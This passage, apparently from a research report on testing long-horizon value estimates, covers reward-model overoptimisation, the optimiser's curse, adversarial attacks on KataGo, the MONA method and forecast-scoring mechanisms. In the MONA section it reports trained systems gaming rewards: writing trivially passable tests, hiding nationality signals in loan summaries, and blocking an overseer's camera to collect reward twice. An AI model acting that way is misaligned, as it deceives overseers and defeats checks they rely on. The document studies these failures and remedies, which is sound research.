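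Li and colleagues estimated each state's reference value from 128 to 256 continuations, stopping early once the 95% interval had narrowed to ±0.04. Because these references are noisy, they also trained critics on FrozenLake, a maze with slippery ice and holes, where they could compare predictions with the true chance of reaching the goal from each square. As the maze grew, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. They kept the training the same for all sizes, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the critics had less practice on each square.

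In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether critics at least predict the direction in which a solution's value changes. In one example, the model wrongly concluded that an equation had only one solution. The simulated chance of success fell by 0.992 at this step, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across many solutions, the critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

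Many true changes are probably too small to measure, which would push any critic's score toward 50%. But in a separate comparison with a fixed policy, counting only changes larger than their estimated noise raised a standard critic's accuracy only from 50.7% to 51.1%. Wang and colleagues' proposed critic, which adds up a contribution from each word or word fragment, reached 53.9%. Models trained with it nevertheless scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on maths and other reasoning tests. Either predicting the direction of change slightly better matters a lot over a long solution, or the new critic helps in some other way.

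### Certified Pokémon positions

Yu's certified positions include pairs in which changing a single fact, such as which Pokémon is faster, turns a certain win into a certain loss, so the true values are about 2 apart. A network passed if its values for the two positions were at least 0.7 apart in the right direction. The networks trained up to mid-August 2026 passed at most 3 of 123 pairs, and most of them separated wins from losses by an average of only 0.05 to 0.14.

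A search program using these same networks found the right move in 11 to 14 of 14 hand-built positions. Search tries out possible moves and often reaches the end of the battle, so it can replace the network's estimate with the actual result. In 33 late endgames, the search's values fell within the certified range with every network, including one whose own values were outside the range 79% of the time.

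This is reassuring about endgames but is weak evidence about openings. A position can be certified only if an exact search can determine its outcome, and in those positions the network's errors do the least harm because search can correct them. Early in a battle, the search has to rely on the network. On about 36,000 positions from practice games, one early network's values were too high by 0.28 in the first two turns and by 0.01 after the seventh. Neither more training nor deeper search removed this early overestimation. A tester should therefore score the network both with and without search, and include positions too far from the end for search to correct the network's errors.

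### A test that separates short-range from long-range accuracy

In a useful simulator test, the tester gives the estimator only short stretches of experience and compares its estimates with the true return over the full horizon. The tester then changes one feature of the environment at a time. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021) similarly varied their experimental conditions to stress-test off-policy methods in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

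*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a good small model that simulates home visits to families, with five levels of family functioning, and calculates the exact value of a visiting policy. It applies seven estimators to the same records in each of 500 repetitions, with horizons from 4 to 64 steps. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) also varies the horizon, from 4 to 24 steps, in an exactly specified grid world. It then repeats the test with fresh records from the new policy, or with a hidden fact revealed early, which helps to separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of missing information.

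In a simpler example, a canal authority can maintain its locks cheaply or fully. A cheaply maintained lock earns 1 per step, but after each step it has a 0.2% chance of failing permanently. A fully maintained lock earns 0.9 per step and never fails. There is no discounting, and each record covers ten steps and begins with a working lock.

One estimator, the *averager*, takes the average reward in these records and assumes that it will continue. The other, the *failure counter*, uses the same records to estimate the chance of failure per step and calculates how many locks will still be working later. With plenty of records, the results are:

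| Total reward over | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full maintenance, true value | 9.0 | 90.0 | 900 |
| Cheap maintenance, true value | 9.9 | 90.7 | 432 |
| Cheap maintenance, averager | 9.9 | 99.1 | 991 |
| Cheap maintenance, failure counter | 9.9 | 90.7 | 432 |

Both estimators are exactly right at ten steps. At 1,000 steps, the averager selects cheap maintenance, which earns less than half as much as full maintenance would have.

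The failure counter looks flawless, so the tester now changes one thing at a time. All records in the next table come from new locks, and the values are for 1,000 steps.

| Change | Full, true value | Cheap, true value | Cheap, failure counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: no failures for 300 steps, then certain failure | 900 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Later reversal: full maintenance earns only 0.6 per step | 600 | 432 | 432 |
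| Rarer disaster: 0.05% chance of failure, and only 100 records | 900 | 787 | 1,000 in 61% of cases |
| Drift: the chance of failure rises steadily from 0 to 0.4% | 900 | 599 | 991 |

The later reversal causes no trouble, although full maintenance now takes 564 steps to overtake cheap maintenance instead of 109. The failure counter gives the wrong answer when there is a delay or drift, and also when the disaster is rarer and the 100 records contain no failure. In the delay case, the records are identical to those of a lock that never fails, so a better calculation wouldn't help and the authority would need records from old locks.

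### What carries over to the real world

The lock simulator tests the method of counting failures and projecting them forward. It doesn't test the authority's estimate for a real lock, which also depends on the quality of the authority's records and on what makes real locks fail. A simulator contains only the mechanisms that somebody put into it. This one has no droughts and no new railway that takes away the canal's traffic, so an estimator that ignores both can get a perfect score.

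Developers may also have tuned their methods to the simulators. Fu and colleagues suggest that fitted Q-evaluation and learned simulators did well on DOPE partly because researchers had spent years improving similar networks on similar tasks. They also chose another method's settings using the true values on one task and kept those settings for the rest. A tester can reduce this problem by building a new environment after the developers have finished.

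Simulators learned from recordings may include mechanisms that no designer thought of, and researchers can compare them with reality over short periods. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) tested one on robots that handle objects. After extra training, its predictions correlated with real outcomes at 0.87. Without that training, such simulators tended to underestimate the robots' performance. The runs lasted at most 40 seconds, so this is little evidence about simulating decades.

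A high correlation can also hide errors among the best options. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared learned simulators with a conventional one on eight robot policies. One learned simulator's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the conventional simulator's success rates. But the three best policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, and it estimated them at about 67%, 69% and 67%, with the best policy slightly the lowest. *PrimeSim*'s own simulator ranked all eight policies in the same order as the conventional one, but this shows only that one simulator can imitate another.

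A reasonable reply to these doubts is that failure in a simulator is informative even when success is not. If a method fails with clean records and a simple environment, anyone who expects it to do better in a messier one needs to explain why. Suppose that 90% of methods that work in the real world pass a simulator test, as do 60% of methods that don't work. If a method has a 50% chance of working before the test, passing raises that chance only to 60%, but failing lowers it to 20%.

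This depends on the test being fair. Importance sampling did badly on DOPE partly because of how the benchmark chose its policies. Yu's networks failed almost every pair, yet the search that used them still chose well. After a failure, the tester should therefore find out which feature of the simulator caused it and whether the real problem shares that feature. Real locks corrode for years before they fail, so the failure counter's mistake in the delay case is a good reason to distrust it on records from new locks.

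## Testing what happens when actions are chosen to maximise the estimate

An estimate can do well on all the tests so far and still become unreliable in use, because people pick the options with the highest estimates, and those tend to be overestimates. A tester therefore has to include this selection in the test.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a foundation compares 100 projects that are each worth 10 million. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 million. The errors average zero, but the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 million, so the project with the highest estimate looks worth about 20 million on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

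| Equally good options | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the chosen one | 0.56σ | 0.85σ | 1.54σ | 2.04σ | 2.51σ | 3.24σ |

The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms. With two options, it falls from 0.56σ when they are equally good to 0.21σ when their true values are 2σ apart, because estimation error then changes which option is chosen less often.

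Auctions have a similar problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. It also cites experiments in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

### Maximising inside a learner

Many reinforcement learning methods value a state by its best-looking action, so the curse enters their training targets:

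target = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a)

Suppose every state offers ten actions, all with a true value of zero, and each estimate has a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 1.54 on average. The learner passes this bias back to the previous state, where taking the maximum again adds another 1.54. The bias b settles at the solution of b = γ(b + 1.54), which is about 14 at γ = 0.9 and 152 at γ = 0.99. Real differences in value between actions would reduce these figures, but the example shows why the problem is worse at long horizons.

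*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, describes the same bias in decision trees. An analyst picks the option with the higher estimate on each branch, then averages those estimates to value the whole tree. The choices may be the best possible given the data, but the estimate for the tree is still too high.

One remedy, known in reinforcement learning as double Q-learning, is to use one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the error that made an action look best doesn't carry over to its estimated value. This removes the bias in the example, but when actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the value of the best one because it sometimes picks a worse action.

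### Picking the best of many estimators

Backtests have the same problem when a tester tries many estimators and keeps the top scorer. If 100 estimators each predict ten independent yes-or-no outcomes by coin toss, there is a 66% chance that at least one gets nine or ten right. A long-horizon backtest may contain ten or fewer independent outcomes.

Selection also favours reckless forecasters like the one in the section on past episodes, who treated a guess about an election as certain. If ten of them each pick a winner at random, the chance that none gets a perfect score is one in 1,024, so the tester will almost always choose one of them. Their expected Brier score on the next election is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for an honest forecast of 50%.

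To avoid this, the tester should keep some episodes out of the comparison and score only the winner on them. Recording how many versions were tried, including those abandoned early, also helps. A hundred small variations on one estimator are less of a problem than a hundred unrelated estimators, because the variations share most of their errors.

### Shrinking the winner's estimate

Now suppose the foundation's projects really do differ. Their true values average 10 million with a standard deviation τ of 3 million, and the errors still have a standard deviation σ of 4 million. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 5 million, and the highest of 100 averages 22.5 million. To correct an estimate, pull it toward the average m:

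corrected estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

The fraction is 9/25, so the estimate of 22.5 million becomes 10 + 0.36 × 12.5 = 14.5 million, which is the chosen project's true value on average.

The best of the 100 projects is worth 17.5 million on average, so the foundation also loses an average of 3 million by not always choosing it. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this loss, called regret, from two measures of overestimation. The chosen project's estimate is on average 8 million above its own true value and 5 million above the value of the best project, and the regret is the difference between the two.

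Shrinkage corrects the first gap but usually doesn't change the regret. If all the errors are equally large, every estimate shrinks by the same fraction and their order stays the same, but it can change when some estimates are more precise than others. An estimate of 20 million with an error of 4 million shrinks to 13.6 million, while an estimate of 16 million with an error of 1 million shrinks only to 15.4 million and becomes the better choice.

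In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that no single correction was best for every purpose. Uncorrected estimates worked best for choosing an option, but they were best for predicting the winner's value only when the options differed a lot. When the options were similar, choosing the winner with one part of the data and estimating its value with the other gave better predictions. Corrections can also add so much noise to an estimate that a decision-maker can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

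The formula assumes that the tester knows the average, the spread of true values (τ) and the size of the errors (σ). *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends this kind of correction, but one reader objected that it isn't obvious what prior to use. This problem is especially serious at long horizons. The foundation can see that its estimates have a standard deviation of 5 million, but they would have the same standard deviation if τ were 4 million and σ were 3 million, and the corrected value would then be 18 million instead of 14.5 million. Telling the two cases apart requires outcomes or independent repeat estimates.

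Companies can estimate these quantities from their many past experiments, but a foundation choosing its first twenty-year project has no comparable record. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, make such estimates at Meta and adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. They report less bias and more accurate intervals than existing methods, even when their modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

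### Errors that search seeks out

Shrinkage also assumes that the errors are random. An estimator that leaves out maintenance costs will overrate every bridge made of cheap steel, even when the tester repeats the estimate with new data. If few past bridges used cheap steel, this error barely affects the estimator's average accuracy. But a designer who searches for the bridge with the highest estimate will probably choose cheap steel.

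In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and a *reward model*, a learned scorer, picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 89.9% of the language model's answers are ordinary and worth 0.5, 10% are good and worth 0.9, and 0.1% are worth 0 but contain something that makes the reward model score them at 1. The reward model scores all the others correctly, so its mean squared error is only 0.001.

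| Answers to choose from (N) | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the chosen answer | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average true value | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would reveal almost nothing wrong. Picking the top-scoring answer from a moderate number also works well, because that answer is mostly a good one. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the sample contains a worthless one 63% of the time, and the reward model always ranks it first.

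Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general result. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the answers the model ordinarily writes. Best-of-N selection makes any answer at most N times as common as before, so the mean squared error on chosen answers can be as high as Nε². For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, the regret compared with some better policy is at most

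C × log(1/ε)/N + √N × ε

C is large if the language model rarely writes the answers that the better policy would give. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the selected answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. In the example, √N × ε is 0.32 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 1,000, where the bound no longer rules out any loss. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the regret does grow at about this rate, so a small average error alone cannot guarantee a small regret.

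### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model as the "true" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the curve

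score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model ordinarily writes, and α and β are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data generally raised the curve. The "true" standard was itself a model, so the study doesn't show where the peak would be for human judgement.

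*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found the same rise and fall across a wide range of simulated environments, and proposed a rule for stopping training before the fall. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on school maths problems, where the reward model's score kept rising with N while the share of correct answers eventually fell. Their method gives less weight to high scores on answers the language model rarely writes, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

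Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier analysis understated how well best-of-N works. They measure success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal by this measure. Performance still declines at large N, but picking at random from the best-scoring fraction 1/M of answers, instead of taking the top one, prevents this. In the example, picking from the top thirtieth gives a true value of about 0.87 even with 1,000 answers, because only 3% of that group are worthless.

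The right choice of M still depends on how common the errors are. Counting wins also treats a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one as equal losses. That is reasonable for comparing chatbot replies, but for decisions with a small chance of disaster, expected value matters more than the win rate.

### Go programs that were sure they were winning

In the example, selection finds errors by chance, but a search that gets feedback can find them much faster. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of games, although it was poor at ordinary Go. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed close to 100% until shortly before it lost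 the stones. Human players could learn the trick and use it without a computer.

Such rings were too rare in KataGo's millions of games against itself for it to learn to value them correctly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, some of which stopped the old attacks. Newly trained opponents still won 91% of games against a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions with these rings, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of network.

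This is a demanding test, since few estimates face an opponent trained specifically to defeat them. But an estimate of outcomes in twenty years is also harder to repair. Go has exact rules and games that end within minutes, so developers can collect as many failures as they like and retrain on them, which they cannot do when each outcome takes twenty years.

### Notifications every seven days

People can exploit a proxy without any sophisticated search. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from a workshop participant, in which a company's past experiments show that changes that raise activity on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team then sends users a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60.

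Suppose 60% of users who return on day 7 are still active on day 60, compared with 20% of the others. The notification raises the share who return on day 7 from 30% to 50%, so the surrogate index predicts that activity on day 60 will rise from 32% to 40%. But if the extra users came back only because of the notification, activity on day 60 stays at 32%.

The index may have been accurate for every earlier experiment, because none of them aimed at day 7. Sigerson and colleagues add that even an index learned from notification experiments can go out of date as the notifications change.

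### A test with increasing pressure

A tester can look for the point at which an estimate stops being reliable:

1. **Choose a measure of selection strength.** This could be the number of options considered, the number of training steps or the distance from past practice.
2. **Find an independent evaluator.** Real outcomes are best. A simulator or a panel of experts can also work, but an evaluator trained on the same data as the estimate may share its errors, and the two will then agree about options that are actually bad.
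3. **Raise the strength in steps,** for example from the best of 1 to the best of 10, 100 and 1,000. At each step, record the average estimate and the average true value of the chosen options.
4. **Start the optimiser afresh.** McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward can fail when someone reuses it to train a new policy from scratch. Success with the policy that was trained alongside it is therefore not enough.
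5. **Compare the gap with the optimiser's curse.** If shrinkage accounts for the gap, random error is a sufficient explanation. If the gap is much larger, look at the chosen options for a feature they share.
6. **Set the limit of use** below the strength at which the gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance.

In the reward model example, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow choosing the best of 30 answers but not the best of 100. The tester needs enough selections at each step to notice rare failures. At N = 30, about 3% of the chosen answers are worthless, so a test with 50 selections has a 22% chance of including none of them. With 100 selections, the chance is 5%.

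The limit has to cover every stage of selection. If 40 teams each submit the plan with the highest estimate out of 25, and head office picks the highest of those, the result is the highest of 1,000 estimates. A more capable optimiser may also find errors that the one in the test missed, so the tester should repeat the test whenever the optimiser changes.

### Limiting the pressure with MONA

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), introduced in the first section, limits how far ahead the optimiser can search. Farquhar and colleagues train the system to choose each action by its immediate reward and the overseer's approval alone:

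action = the a that maximises r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

They prove that if the approval equals the true future value under some expert's policy, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the true future value under the best policy, the trained system is optimal.

They tested the method in three settings where an agent can exploit the reward by combining two or more steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that trivial code could pass, so it earned high reward but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

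In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its performance.

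The third was a small grid with two blocks, where the agent had to push one into a hole. If it blocked a camera with the first block, it could push in both and collect the reward twice. A one-step optimiser did the task as intended, while one that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without cheating.

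The loan task also shows why approval should not depend on an action's results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who notice the hidden signals may correctly predict a high reward without saying why.

MONA has drawbacks besides the loss of brilliant moves that no overseer would approve. It does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that contains the expected test answers, so designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. The optimiser's curse still applies within each step, because the system looks for the action with the highest approval. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented the method as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend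 it for the systems of the time.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera task to study how to build the approval. Heath took figures from the original experiment's released results and did not repeat the full training. In those results, the agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

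Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two small learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best version never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Because the agent so rarely did the task, it had little chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. Training for as long as the original and measuring cheating along the way would show whether the agent learns the task or learns to exploit errors in the learned approval.

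## Scoring estimates whose outcomes will never be seen

Testing an estimate under optimisation pressure requires an independent evaluator, and the best evaluator is the real outcome. When nobody will ever see it, a tester can still compare the estimate with other people's answers. Well-designed payments can make it profitable for those people to answer carefully and honestly, but they may still all make the same mistake.

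### Why some outcomes never arrive

Outcomes stay out of reach for several reasons:

- Nobody took the action. A city that built a tram will never learn how many passengers the rejected bus line would have carried.
- The date is too distant. Nobody who forecasts the condition of a nuclear waste store in 2300 will live to collect a reward.
- Nobody else can measure the quantity. Only the patient in a drug trial knows how much pain they felt.
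- The event would leave nobody to do the scoring, or make the reward worthless.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the last problem with a company that asks an adviser to estimate its risk of bankruptcy. Suppose the fee is 100 × (1 − squared error), but a bankrupt company pays nothing. The adviser is then paid only if the company survives, so answering 0% earns the most whatever the true risk. If the risk is 30%, for example, an honest adviser earns 91 when the company survives, while one who answers 0% earns 100.

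A small chance of seeing the outcome is enough to give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A funder who wants to know whether ten studies would replicate can ask forecasters about all ten, rerun one, and pay them according to how well they predicted that result, as long as nobody knows beforehand which study it will be. If a decision-maker chooses partly by lottery, the same approach works for actions that would otherwise be rejected, but few governments would be willing to choose a pension system this way.

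A forecast of what will happen *if* the government acts can misrepresent the effect of acting. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that a forecaster in 2020 might have expected more COVID-19 deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying. They instead asked about a mandate imposed immediately with everything else unchanged. Policymakers need an answer to that question, but no real outcome can settle it.

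### Predicting another skilled group's answer

*Reciprocal scoring* splits skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

Suppose a forecaster's prize is 100 minus the squared difference, in percentage points, between her answer and the other team's median. She thinks the risk of a dam failing by 2100 is 12%, but she expects the other team's median to be 5%. If she is right about the median, answering 12% would earn her 51 and answering 5% would earn her 100. Honesty is her best strategy only when she expects the other team to reach her own best estimate, for example because she thinks they are equally careful and have the same information.

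Karger and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example in which three forecasters estimate pandemic deaths over the next century. They can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three answers match. Once they all give the same answer, whichever it is, no forecaster gains by switching alone, and agreeing on 0 saves everyone the work. The problem disappears if one forecaster always does the modelling, the others know this, and they all expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

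To compare the method with scoring on real outcomes, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast the answers to ten questions, less than four weeks ahead, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The table shows errors relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

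| Scored against | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring on the central forecasts and slightly worse on the whole range (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But Lehmann notes that the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict real outcomes, so participants had good reason to treat the panel's answers as close to the truth. Questions about 2100 have no panel of forecasters competing on real outcomes.

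In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but that year's toll had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who had predicted either toll correctly would have lost money for being too far from the other team. The errors cast doubt on the estimated number of lives each policy would save, since that depends partly on how many people would otherwise have died.

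### The existential-risk tournament

The 2022 tournament on existential risk, discussed in the section on calibration, used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other people would guess, rather than for predicting extinction.

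The tournament's resolved questions give an idea of what matching other forecasters would have rewarded. One concerned how well language models would score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a 25% probability to the result that models achieved, and superforecasters gave 7.2%. Here is how the experts would have compared with an imaginary forecaster who said 60%:

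| Forecast | Squared error against the outcome | Squared distance from the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Scoring against the superforecasters reverses the order. Both groups also gave less than a 50% chance to the actual results on two other language-model tests, MATH and QuALITY. All three questions depended on the same rapid progress in AI, so the errors amount to little more than one shared mistake. However, this kind of score cannot detect shared mistakes.

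### Scoring against a combined forecast

*Proxy scoring* compares each forecast with a combination of other people's forecasts. It can be steadier than scoring on outcomes, because a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance gets a Brier score of 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found the method competitive with outcome scoring on data from a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions.

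Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, applied this to language models. Their scores correlated strongly with Brier scores on resolved questions and predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores did. How the forecasts were combined mattered a lot, and simple averages and medians sometimes did badly. The best method averaged the log-odds and then pushed the result away from 50%. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the first step gives 71%, and doubling the log-odds raises it to 85%.

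These results concern questions that resolve, so a tester can check which combination works. Nobody can choose the right adjustment for 2100 this way. Models trained on similar text may also share errors. This matters for Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), who propose scoring language models against one another, in both evaluation and training, on tasks where human supervision is too weak to catch deceptive answers.

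### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested it with a game in which children visit one of two houses that give out two candies in different proportions. Each player secretly receives a candy from the same house and tells a clown which kind it was. One version pays as follows:

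| | Other player claims candy 1 | Other player claims candy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You claim candy 1 | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You claim candy 2 | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If p is the chance that the other player claims candy 1, claiming candy 1 pays more when

1.50p + 0.10(1 − p) > 0.30p + 1.20(1 − p)

which means p > 0.48. Receiving candy 1 makes it more likely that the other player received it too. Honesty is the best reply to honesty if p is above 0.48 for players who received candy 1 and below 0.48 for those who received candy 2. Whoever sets the payments has to know these probabilities.

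Honest players earn $0.91 on average, but if everyone claims candy 1 regardless of what they received, each earns $1.50. In games of 20 or 30 rounds, most players settled on a fixed answer when it paid more than honesty. Under another payment rule, players earned $0.15 when they all gave the same answer and $0.50 when they were honest. This rule discouraged fixed answers but didn't make players honest. Most players told the truth when the payments did not use peer prediction.

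The experiment's conditions disadvantaged peer prediction, because players had many rounds to learn to coordinate and telling the truth took no effort. A flat fee would probably do worse if an honest answer took a week of research.

Later designs remove some of the bad incentives. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to choose payments for yes-or-no reports so that honesty pays more than any other stable strategy. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that in a large class of designs where the organiser doesn't know the probabilities, at least one scheme in which people swap the labels pays at least as much as honesty. For example, if all inspectors call safe bridges dangerous and dangerous ones safe, their reports agree just as often as honest reports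 would.

When there are many similar cases, a tester can pay for informative answers instead of simple agreement. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes paying a hospital according to how much its labels for medical images reveal about another hospital's labels. Two hospitals that call every scan healthy earn nothing, because their labels reveal nothing about each other. However, the scheme can still pay well for a shared error, such as when both hospitals mistake the mark of a particular scanner for a sign of disease.

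### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) works without knowing the probabilities in advance. It asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. Someone's score is

ln(actual share giving their answer ÷ average predicted share) + a score for the accuracy of their predictions

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of engineers say that a sea wall will fail by 2100, but every engineer predicted 25%. The first part is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for those who said it will fail and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for the rest. The prediction score is −0.05 for everyone.

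The rule gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. An engineer who has seen signs of weakness will expect others to have seen them too, so she will expect the answer "it will fail" to be more common than the average prediction. Answering honestly is therefore each respondent's best strategy when the others are honest, provided there are many respondents, they share the same prior beliefs, and they would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

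When the two parts count equally, the scores always average zero. If all the engineers agree to answer "it will hold" and predict that everyone else will give the same answer, they each score zero, so on average they lose nothing by skipping the inspection.

Most experiments on the truth serum told participants that honesty would maximise their reward without explaining the rule. Lehmann points out that such experiments test the statement rather than the scoring. In one, people said hypothetically that they would donate 77% of their earnings, but only 47% after hearing this statement. People who really had to donate gave 44%. The statement clearly reduced exaggeration, but people were answering about their own generosity, which they know more about than future events. In a study of American football forecasts, even participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse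 than media experts. After reviewing more than 25 such mechanisms, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend any for use in policy or business.

### Markets that settle on a later participant's report

A *self-resolving market* uses its own final price in place of the outcome. In the design of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders arrive one at a time and each may change the market's probability. After each trade, the market has a small chance of closing. If it closes at r, a trader who moved the probability from q₀ to q earns

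r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

A trader who moves the market price from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. The last few traders get a flat fee instead, so that everyone paid based on the closing price is followed by several traders with new information. Without those later traders, someone could profit by exaggerating, because the final trader would partly believe the exaggeration.

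Honesty is a trader's best strategy if the other traders are honest, everyone has the same prior beliefs, and enough informed traders trade after them. Each trader's information must also be independent of the others', given the truth. This condition fails if they have all read the same flawed study.

If everyone repeats the current price, they all earn zero, so laziness is less attractive than under simple agreement. But traders can still gain by colluding. Suppose honest trading would move the price from 50% to 60% and earn the traders 0.02 in total. If they agree to push it to 99% instead, they earn 0.64, and the flat-fee traders lose nothing by leaving it there. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also raises concerns about the assumptions that traders don't care about the outcome and that their predictions don't affect it. Both assumptions would fail if a construction firm could win a contract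 by making a dam look valuable.

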